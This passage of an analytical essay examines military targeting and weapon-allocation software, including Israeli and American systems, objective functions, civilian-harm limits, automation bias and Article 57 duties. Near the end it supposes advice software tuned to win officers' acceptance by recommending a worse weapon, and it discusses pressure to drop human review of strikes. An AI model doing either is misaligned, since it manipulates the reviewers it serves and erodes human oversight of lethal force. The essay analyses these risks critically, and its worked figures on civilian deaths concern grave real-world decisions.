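| 10 | Unguided | Unguided | Guided | 2.3 | 19 |
| 20 | Unguided | Unguided | Unguided | 2.1 | 29 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 10 makes an attack on house C feasible. It also changes the attack on house B, which was already feasible. The cheaper bomb is now within the limit there, so expected deaths rise from 4 to 9. Across 1,000 houses like B, the same change would add 5,000 expected deaths.

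Raising the limit again, from 10 to 20, moves house C to the cheaper bomb, which adds 10 civilian deaths and makes the militant less likely to die. No more houses become feasible to attack. The score still improves, because the saving on the bomb outweighs the lower chance of success. The extra deaths don't affect the score because the program uses a hard limit with no penalty.

An officer who reviews only the attack on house B sees 9 expected deaths and a limit of 10. Unless the screen shows the guided bomb as an option, the officer cannot tell that a different weapon would cut the expected deaths by more than half. An error in the estimates can have the same effect as a change of policy. If the software counts only half the people present, a limit of 10 permits the same attacks as a limit of 20 with correct counts.

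A man interviewed in the London Review of Books said that sitting in an office and setting the parameters by which an algorithm can allow civilian deaths is "the ultimate abdication of responsibility". In the example, the person who sets the limit never sees any of the houses, but has more influence over the number of deaths than anyone who reviews a single house.

### Strike waves over Iran

By the 2026 war with Iran, the Israeli Air Force was planning its strikes with a system called Loham. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* says it links the military's target bank with the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces, so that commanders can plan waves involving hundreds of aircraft. Col. Rotem Bashi, who commands the unit that develops it, called it the core system for Air Force strike planning and said it first became operational in the June 2025 war. A strike planned in Loham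 reaches the pilot as a mission. No public source says whether Loham replaced Fire Factory, absorbed it or is unrelated to it.

Loham has the inputs needed to compute a joint assignment, but it may not compute one. It could be a shared workspace in which people pair targets with aircraft themselves, as they do in the American Master Air Attack Plan Toolkit. The Jerusalem Post, which spells the name LOCHEM, wrote that the system "handled all the planning" for attacks on Iran. Bashi himself made a weaker claim, that his unit's digital tools "helped decide priorities" and helped integrate the planning of whole waves. He told Ynet that the military has tools that help build attack plans and give commanders recommendations.

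A companion system, Gantt-IT, manages timing across the Israeli forces. It is meant to stop two units from attacking the same objective at the same time, and to prevent airstrikes on a target while ground troops are there. Bashi also said his unit's tools could influence an aircraft's path so that it concentrated on some targets more than others, which suggests planners could shift effort between targets during an operation.

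Ynet reports a pace of more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, a total that may include American strikes. In Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior military official said strikes on this scale would have been impossible without automated tools that can synchronize hundreds of actions at once. The military says a human always makes the final decision to open fire.

The Jerusalem Post asked Bashi how the new system had affected priorities among 2,600 military-industrial targets and 2,200 targets connected with the Iranian regime's hold on power. He declined to give specifics, citing operational security. If software compared a missile factory with a headquarters of the Basij, the militia the regime uses against protesters, somebody had to set their relative values.

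## The arguments over whether narrow allocation tools add up to a planner

American and Israeli officials insist that a person makes the final decision to strike. Critics can accept that and still argue that the software, or whoever configured it, has already done the planning. The two sides disagree about how much is left to decide when someone approves a weapon-target pairing.

### Arithmetic in the service of a human plan

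Admiral Brad Cooper gave the official position in a video on 11 March 2026, the twelfth day of the war with Iran. He said that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could make faster and smarter decisions, and that humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot". He did not name the tools. American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

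On this view, the plan belongs to the people who choose the objectives, approve the targets, and supply the target values and limits. The best allocation follows from those inputs by calculation. The program adds no aim of its own, and a person can reject the result.

Former commanders make a similar case in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026). Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his staff left much of the information they collected unused because they had too few analysts. David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. He thinks the important question is whether commanders keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems,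 so it is not an obvious source of rules for software that only recommends a pairing.

A study from the 1950s supports this position better than the official statements do. The Air Force had asked RAND, a research organization that advised it, to find the best locations for overseas bomber bases. RAND's Albert Wohlstetter, who nearly turned the job down as tedious, realized that the overseas bases would become vulnerable as Soviet forces improved. His team asked instead how many bombers would survive a surprise attack. Barry Watts, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017) that the team recommended basing the bombers in the United States and refuelling them on the ground overseas. The study saved a billion dollars in planned construction. A program built to answer the original question would have compared climate and terrain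 at the overseas sites. Allocation software likewise solves only the problem it is given, and people have to notice when that problem is the wrong one.

But Cooper's list omits the choice of weapon, which Maven's recommender helps to make. When weapons are short, allocation also settles part of "what not to shoot". An officer who sees only the proposed strikes hasn't decided to leave the remaining targets alone.

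The comparison with arithmetic also obscures a difference between two kinds of help. In his lecture *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, the RAND economist McKean (1953) compared one kind to consumer research, which describes several television sets and leaves the buyer to choose. The other kind identifies the best course of action, which usually requires the researcher to choose the test of what counts as best. A table of flight times and expected damage is the first kind of help, while a ranked list is the second, because somebody has already decided how many minutes of delay are worth a given amount of damage.

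Officials don't always describe the software's role modestly either. In a sworn declaration quoted by Task & Purpose, Stanley said that the military had used AI to "deploy" more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in four days. That wording could cover anything from reading drone images to pairing weapons with targets, so it neither confirms nor refutes Cooper's account.

### Planning by setting the formula

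One argument holds that the person who sets the objective function does the planning, and the software carries out the plan. Choosing the function means choosing which outcomes to prefer. Once the function, the constraints and the data are fixed, the answer is largely fixed too, though ties and the solver's shortcuts can change it. If nobody reviews the result, the choice of function determines what happens.

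Economists at RAND worried about the choice of objective function long before modern targeting software. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that analysts commonly assumed "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind", using another name for an objective function. He wrote that calculating with the wrong one amounts to answering the wrong question.

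A sensible-sounding criterion can favor the wrong option. Watts quotes McKean's later example of two bombing systems, one that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another that destroys 200 for $50 billion. The first destroys more targets per dollar but might lose the war. Weapon-target assignment can have the same problem. In the earlier example with three identical weapons, the best assignment destroys an expected value of 11.1, or 3.7 per weapon. A program set to maximize the value destroyed per weapon would fire once at target A, for a value of 5, and keep the other two weapons.

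In 1950 a large RAND study used ratios of this kind, such as damage to Soviet industry per pound of aircraft lost, and recommended a turboprop bomber. The Air Force rejected the recommendation. Watts considers that the right decision because the study left out wider considerations such as overall defence strategy. Senior officers had time to question a study that took years, but a duty officer with a minute to approve a pairing is unlikely to question the formula behind it.

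McKean defines "sub-optimization", Hitch's term, as choosing among a relatively narrow list of options at a level below the top of an organization. All large organizations have to do this, but a department can improve by its own test while the whole organization does worse. For example, a delivery department might choose the cheapest way to guarantee delivery within 48 hours and raise another department's transport costs.

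McKean defines the cost of using something as what the organization gives up by not using it elsewhere. Equipment already in stock can look free to the department that has it. He thought this mattered less in private firms, where market prices help show what things are worth, than in comparing military operations. For example, a battery crew deciding whether to fire its only missile at a truck has no market price to guide the decision.

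McKean suggested charging departments for what they use, as the Navy did when it sold clothing and printing services to military units. The same idea can correct a target-by-target ranking. Take the earlier example in which only the missile could reach the radar, with a 0.8 chance, and it beat the gun against the truck by 0.9 to 0.7. Suppose the ranking program subtracts a price for using the missile but charges nothing for the gun:

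| Price of the missile | Best choice for the truck | Best choice for the radar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Missile | Missile | Both lists ask for the same missile |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | Gun | Missile | The best joint assignment, worth 1.5 |
| Above 0.8 | Gun | Nothing | The missile stays unused |

At a price of 0.5, separate rankings for the radar and the truck give the same answer as considering them together, because the price replaces the comparison between the two targets. Whoever set the price made the most important decision in the plan, perhaps without knowing that either target exists.

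That last point is also the best reply to the argument. A person who assigns a value in January to targets that appear in March has made a policy, and calling this planning uses the word too loosely. Several people may also have shaped the values. A commander approves an order of priority, a staff officer turns it into numbers, and a programmer supplies defaults for whatever they left blank. It may be that none of them preferred the resulting allocation to another.

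Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, offers a way to reconcile the two views. He saw no essential difference between means and ends, because one level's end is a means for the level above. Destroying rocket launchers is the goal for an artillery staff, but for the corps commander it is a way to get troops across a river. The person who gives launchers a value of 9 is both carrying out the commander's plan and making a plan for the guns. The second argument is therefore right that the choice of formula is a planning decision, but it doesn't follow that one person has foreseen and chosen everything the software proposes.

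### Planning by a chain of tools

Programs that do not plan individually can also plan when combined. In the earlier example of the missile, the gun and the two targets, three simple programs could work in sequence. The first lists the six possible ways to use or hold the two weapons, with no information about the outcomes. The second calculates the expected number of targets destroyed for one combination at a time, without comparing combinations. The third sorts a list of numbers. Together they find the best joint assignment. The sequence passes the first two of the four planning tests, predicting outcomes and making trade-offs between targets, although no single program passes both.

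Inspecting each tool separately can therefore miss the planning. This matters because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose connecting more of the tools. In one example, a headquarters' decision-support system triggers the preparation of Tomahawk missile missions. In another, it feeds the commander's guidance and priorities directly into the software that produces the Air Tasking Order.

A chain of tools can also determine which munition a force relies on without planning it. Suppose one tool recommends rockets or shells for each mission, and another loads each day's supply trucks in proportion to what the guns used the day before. Rockets arrive faster, so the first tool uses them for a share of missions 1.1 times their share of the stock. If rockets start at half the stock, they will make up about 80% of deliveries after five days. Neither tool compares a force that relies on rockets with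 one that relies on shells, and no officer chooses between them. A staff that found too few shells on the sixth day might suspect a plan, but a feedback loop between the tools would have caused the shortage.

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case that systems like these need not become agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a task, rather than as a single mind pursuing its own goals. Planning can be one such service, which takes a bounded problem and returns a plan using bounded time and resources. Drexler argues that even superintelligent systems could safely provide design and planning services, and that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent maximizing a single measure.

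According to a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a service with a bounded task does not run a long-term planning process. It therefore lacks instrumental subgoals that help with almost any long-term aim, such as acquiring resources, unless they help with the task before the service reaches its bound.

Allocation software fits this description well, including the exception. A program that holds back an interceptor for a second missile conserves a resource only because its formula assigns a value to that missile's target within the period it covers. Once the calculation ends, the program has no further tendency to keep interceptors. It also cannot order more of them unless someone has included that among its possible actions. Such a program can make a plan that is a serious mistake without having any goals beyond its formula.

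Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI" also relies on separating advice from action. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, takes the opposite side. In targeting, the argument for Gwern's thesis doesn't require the software to have goals. If a mobile launcher will leave in ten minutes and a missile takes six minutes to reach it, a five-minute review makes the strike impossible, while a program that fires without review has four minutes to spare. A force that loses enough targets this way will be tempted to remove the review.

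Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems. This may well be true, because saving a few minutes rarely matters when choosing a war's objectives. But pairing a weapon with a target is usually a tactical decision, and there minutes can matter a great deal. Drexler also writes that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need further study, so his argument does not guarantee that every chain of tools is safe.

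Another problem is that a program that gives advice can be tuned to get its recommendations accepted. Drexler distinguishes optimizing for overall results from optimizing for the results of an action if the client takes it. Suppose weapon A has a 90% chance of success, but officers accept it only 60% of the time. Weapon B has an 80% chance, and they accept it 95% of the time. When officers reject a recommendation, they choose something with a 50% chance. Recommending A gives an average success rate of 74%, and recommending B gives 78.5%. A program tuned for overall results would recommend B, the worse weapon, because officers accept it more often.

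The standard assignment formula avoids this problem because it does not predict how an officer will respond. A supplier could introduce the problem by adjusting the rankings to raise the acceptance rate. Acceptance would then be poor evidence that the software gives good advice.

### When approval is too brief to be a decision

The first argument depends on a person being able to reject the result. Critics reply that someone who approves it without enough time and information to choose differently is only passing along the program's choice, not making a decision. Research on automation bias supports this concern.

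Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these tools, list several ways human review could weaken. Officers may stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done it. Leaders who see how fast the software moves information may underestimate the people and time that the remaining judgments need. Programs can also attach high confidence to wrong answers, so an officer in a hurry cannot rely on the confidence scores to find the doubtful cases.

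Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who hand more of their thinking to AI tools score lower on critical thinking, but this is a correlation, and people who think less critically may hand over more. Applying results from office work or classrooms directly to a trained targeting staff would also be a mistake.

The main reply is that faster software can leave more time for judgment. In their study of ammunition supply, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that a staff could use the time saved either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. Suppose ten planners now each spend 12 hours drafting and checking plans for 200 missions, or 36 minutes of work per mission. If software drafts the plans in minutes and nothing else changes, they can spend nearly all of that time on checking. But if the headquarters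 cuts the team to four people and the time to three hours, only 3.6 minutes per mission remain.

Both outcomes use the same software. For air tasking, though, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect benefits including smaller staffs and a shorter cycle, and time cut from the cycle cannot also be used for review. According to The Decoder (2026), Pentagon guidance on adopting AI directs officials to handle risk assessments and organizational obstacles as if the country were already at war, and to favour speed. The guidance does not address how long an officer studies a strike, but it is a reason to doubt that the saved time will go to review by default.

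An officer's two-second approval of a strike on a bridge can rest on two days of study by the staff. But if the program has just replaced a small bomb with a large one because another mission took the small one, that study may not cover the change. The useful measure is how much time people had to consider what the program added or altered.

At a later Pentagon briefing, reported by New Kerala (2026), Cooper said that humans were "always in the loop". That can be true whether an officer has 36 minutes or four seconds to approve a target. The claim that approval is too brief therefore has to be tested separately for each headquarters and each kind of mission. The public record does not contain enough evidence to settle it for Maven or the Israeli systems.

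### Article 57 and the choice of weapons and targets

The law of war governs some of these choices. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to choose weapons with care to limit harm to civilians. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, attackers must also choose the one whose attack they expect to endanger civilians least. As treaty law, these duties bind the states party to the Protocol.

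The duty of care in choosing weapons may seem to concern one attack at a time, but under a shortage it concerns the whole allocation. Suppose a force has one small precise bomb and one ordinary bomb, and either would destroy either of two targets. The expected civilian deaths are:

| Target | Precise bomb | Ordinary bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel depot | 1 | 3 |
| Warehouse beside flats | 2 | 12 |

An officer who considers the depot first will choose the precise bomb, which saves two lives there. That leaves the ordinary bomb for the warehouse, and the two attacks together would kill an expected 13 civilians. Swapping the bombs would reduce that to 5. Each choice looks careful when the officer makes it, because there is no other bomb left to choose for the warehouse. Taking proper care over the warehouse means considering it before committing the precise bomb to the depot.

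The duty to choose between similar objectives concerns allocation even more directly, since it determines which target gets a weapon at all. Suppose destroying either of two bridges would stop the same convoy. The first has a target value of 10 and 6 expected civilian deaths, and the second has a value of 9.8 and 1 expected death. A program that has one weapon and maximizes target value picks the first bridge for a gain of 0.2. Using civilian harm only to break exact ties would not change this, because the values differ. Someone has to decide how close two values must be to count as similar. If the tolerance is 5%, the program would choose the second bridge because it has fewer expected deaths.

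With two weapons, a formula that adds up target values would assign one to each bridge, although attacking one is enough to stop the convoy. The program can apply the duty only if its data record that the bridges serve the same purpose. A target-by-target ranking cannot apply it, because somebody has already chosen the target.

A legal reviewer who sees only one proposed strike may therefore lack the information to judge either duty. The reviewer would need to know which other weapons were available before the program committed them, and which other targets could have been struck for a similar result.

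### Making the choices visible

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest well-designed interfaces, training and certification as partial remedies for automation bias. They also call for continuous testing and for retraining both the algorithms and their users. These measures would help an officer question a recommendation, and four others would show the choices behind it.

One option is to log the settings as well as the clicks. For each proposal, the log would record the target values, weights, kill probabilities and civilian-harm limits in force, and who had changed them and when. Investigators could then rerun the program with the previous day's settings. If a proposed strike disappears when they restore the old civilian-harm limit, they know that changing the limit made the strike possible. A log can't stop a bad strike, but it could keep an inquiry from blaming the last officer who clicked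 for a decision someone else made a week earlier.

The program could also show the plans it rejected. These alternatives should differ from the proposed plan in ways people care about. For example, it might show a plan that scores 0.3 points lower on target value but is expected to kill eight fewer civilians, along with a list of the targets left without weapons. McKean recommended something similar for cases where nobody can settle on a single objective. The analyst works out the best way to meet each of several possible objectives and lets the client choose.

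Staff can also test how sensitive a plan is to the target values. The program varies each value at random by up to 10%, recomputes the plan 100 times and counts how often each pairing appears. A pairing that appears in 98 of the runs depends little on exact values, while one that appears in 55 may depend on how staff rounded them. An officer with an hour to review 200 pairings has 18 seconds for each. If the test marks 40 as fragile, the officer could spend 90 seconds on each of those, but only by accepting the other 160 without review. That would be a mistake if the test is the only check, because a school that staff have wrongly listed as a barracks will keep a high value in every run, and its pairing may look stable.

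The last measure is to review the objective function before an operation and whenever the commander's guidance changes. McKean's rule was that people at lower levels should use the test that top executives would use if they examined the problem themselves. For each of 20 past cases, the commander could choose between two plans without seeing their scores, and staff could then compare the choices with the program's. If the commander repeatedly prefers the plan with the lower score, the formula may be missing something, such as the need to keep a bridge intact for the force's own troops. The commander may also be wrong in some cases. The review lets them discuss these disagreements without keeping aircraft waiting for targets.
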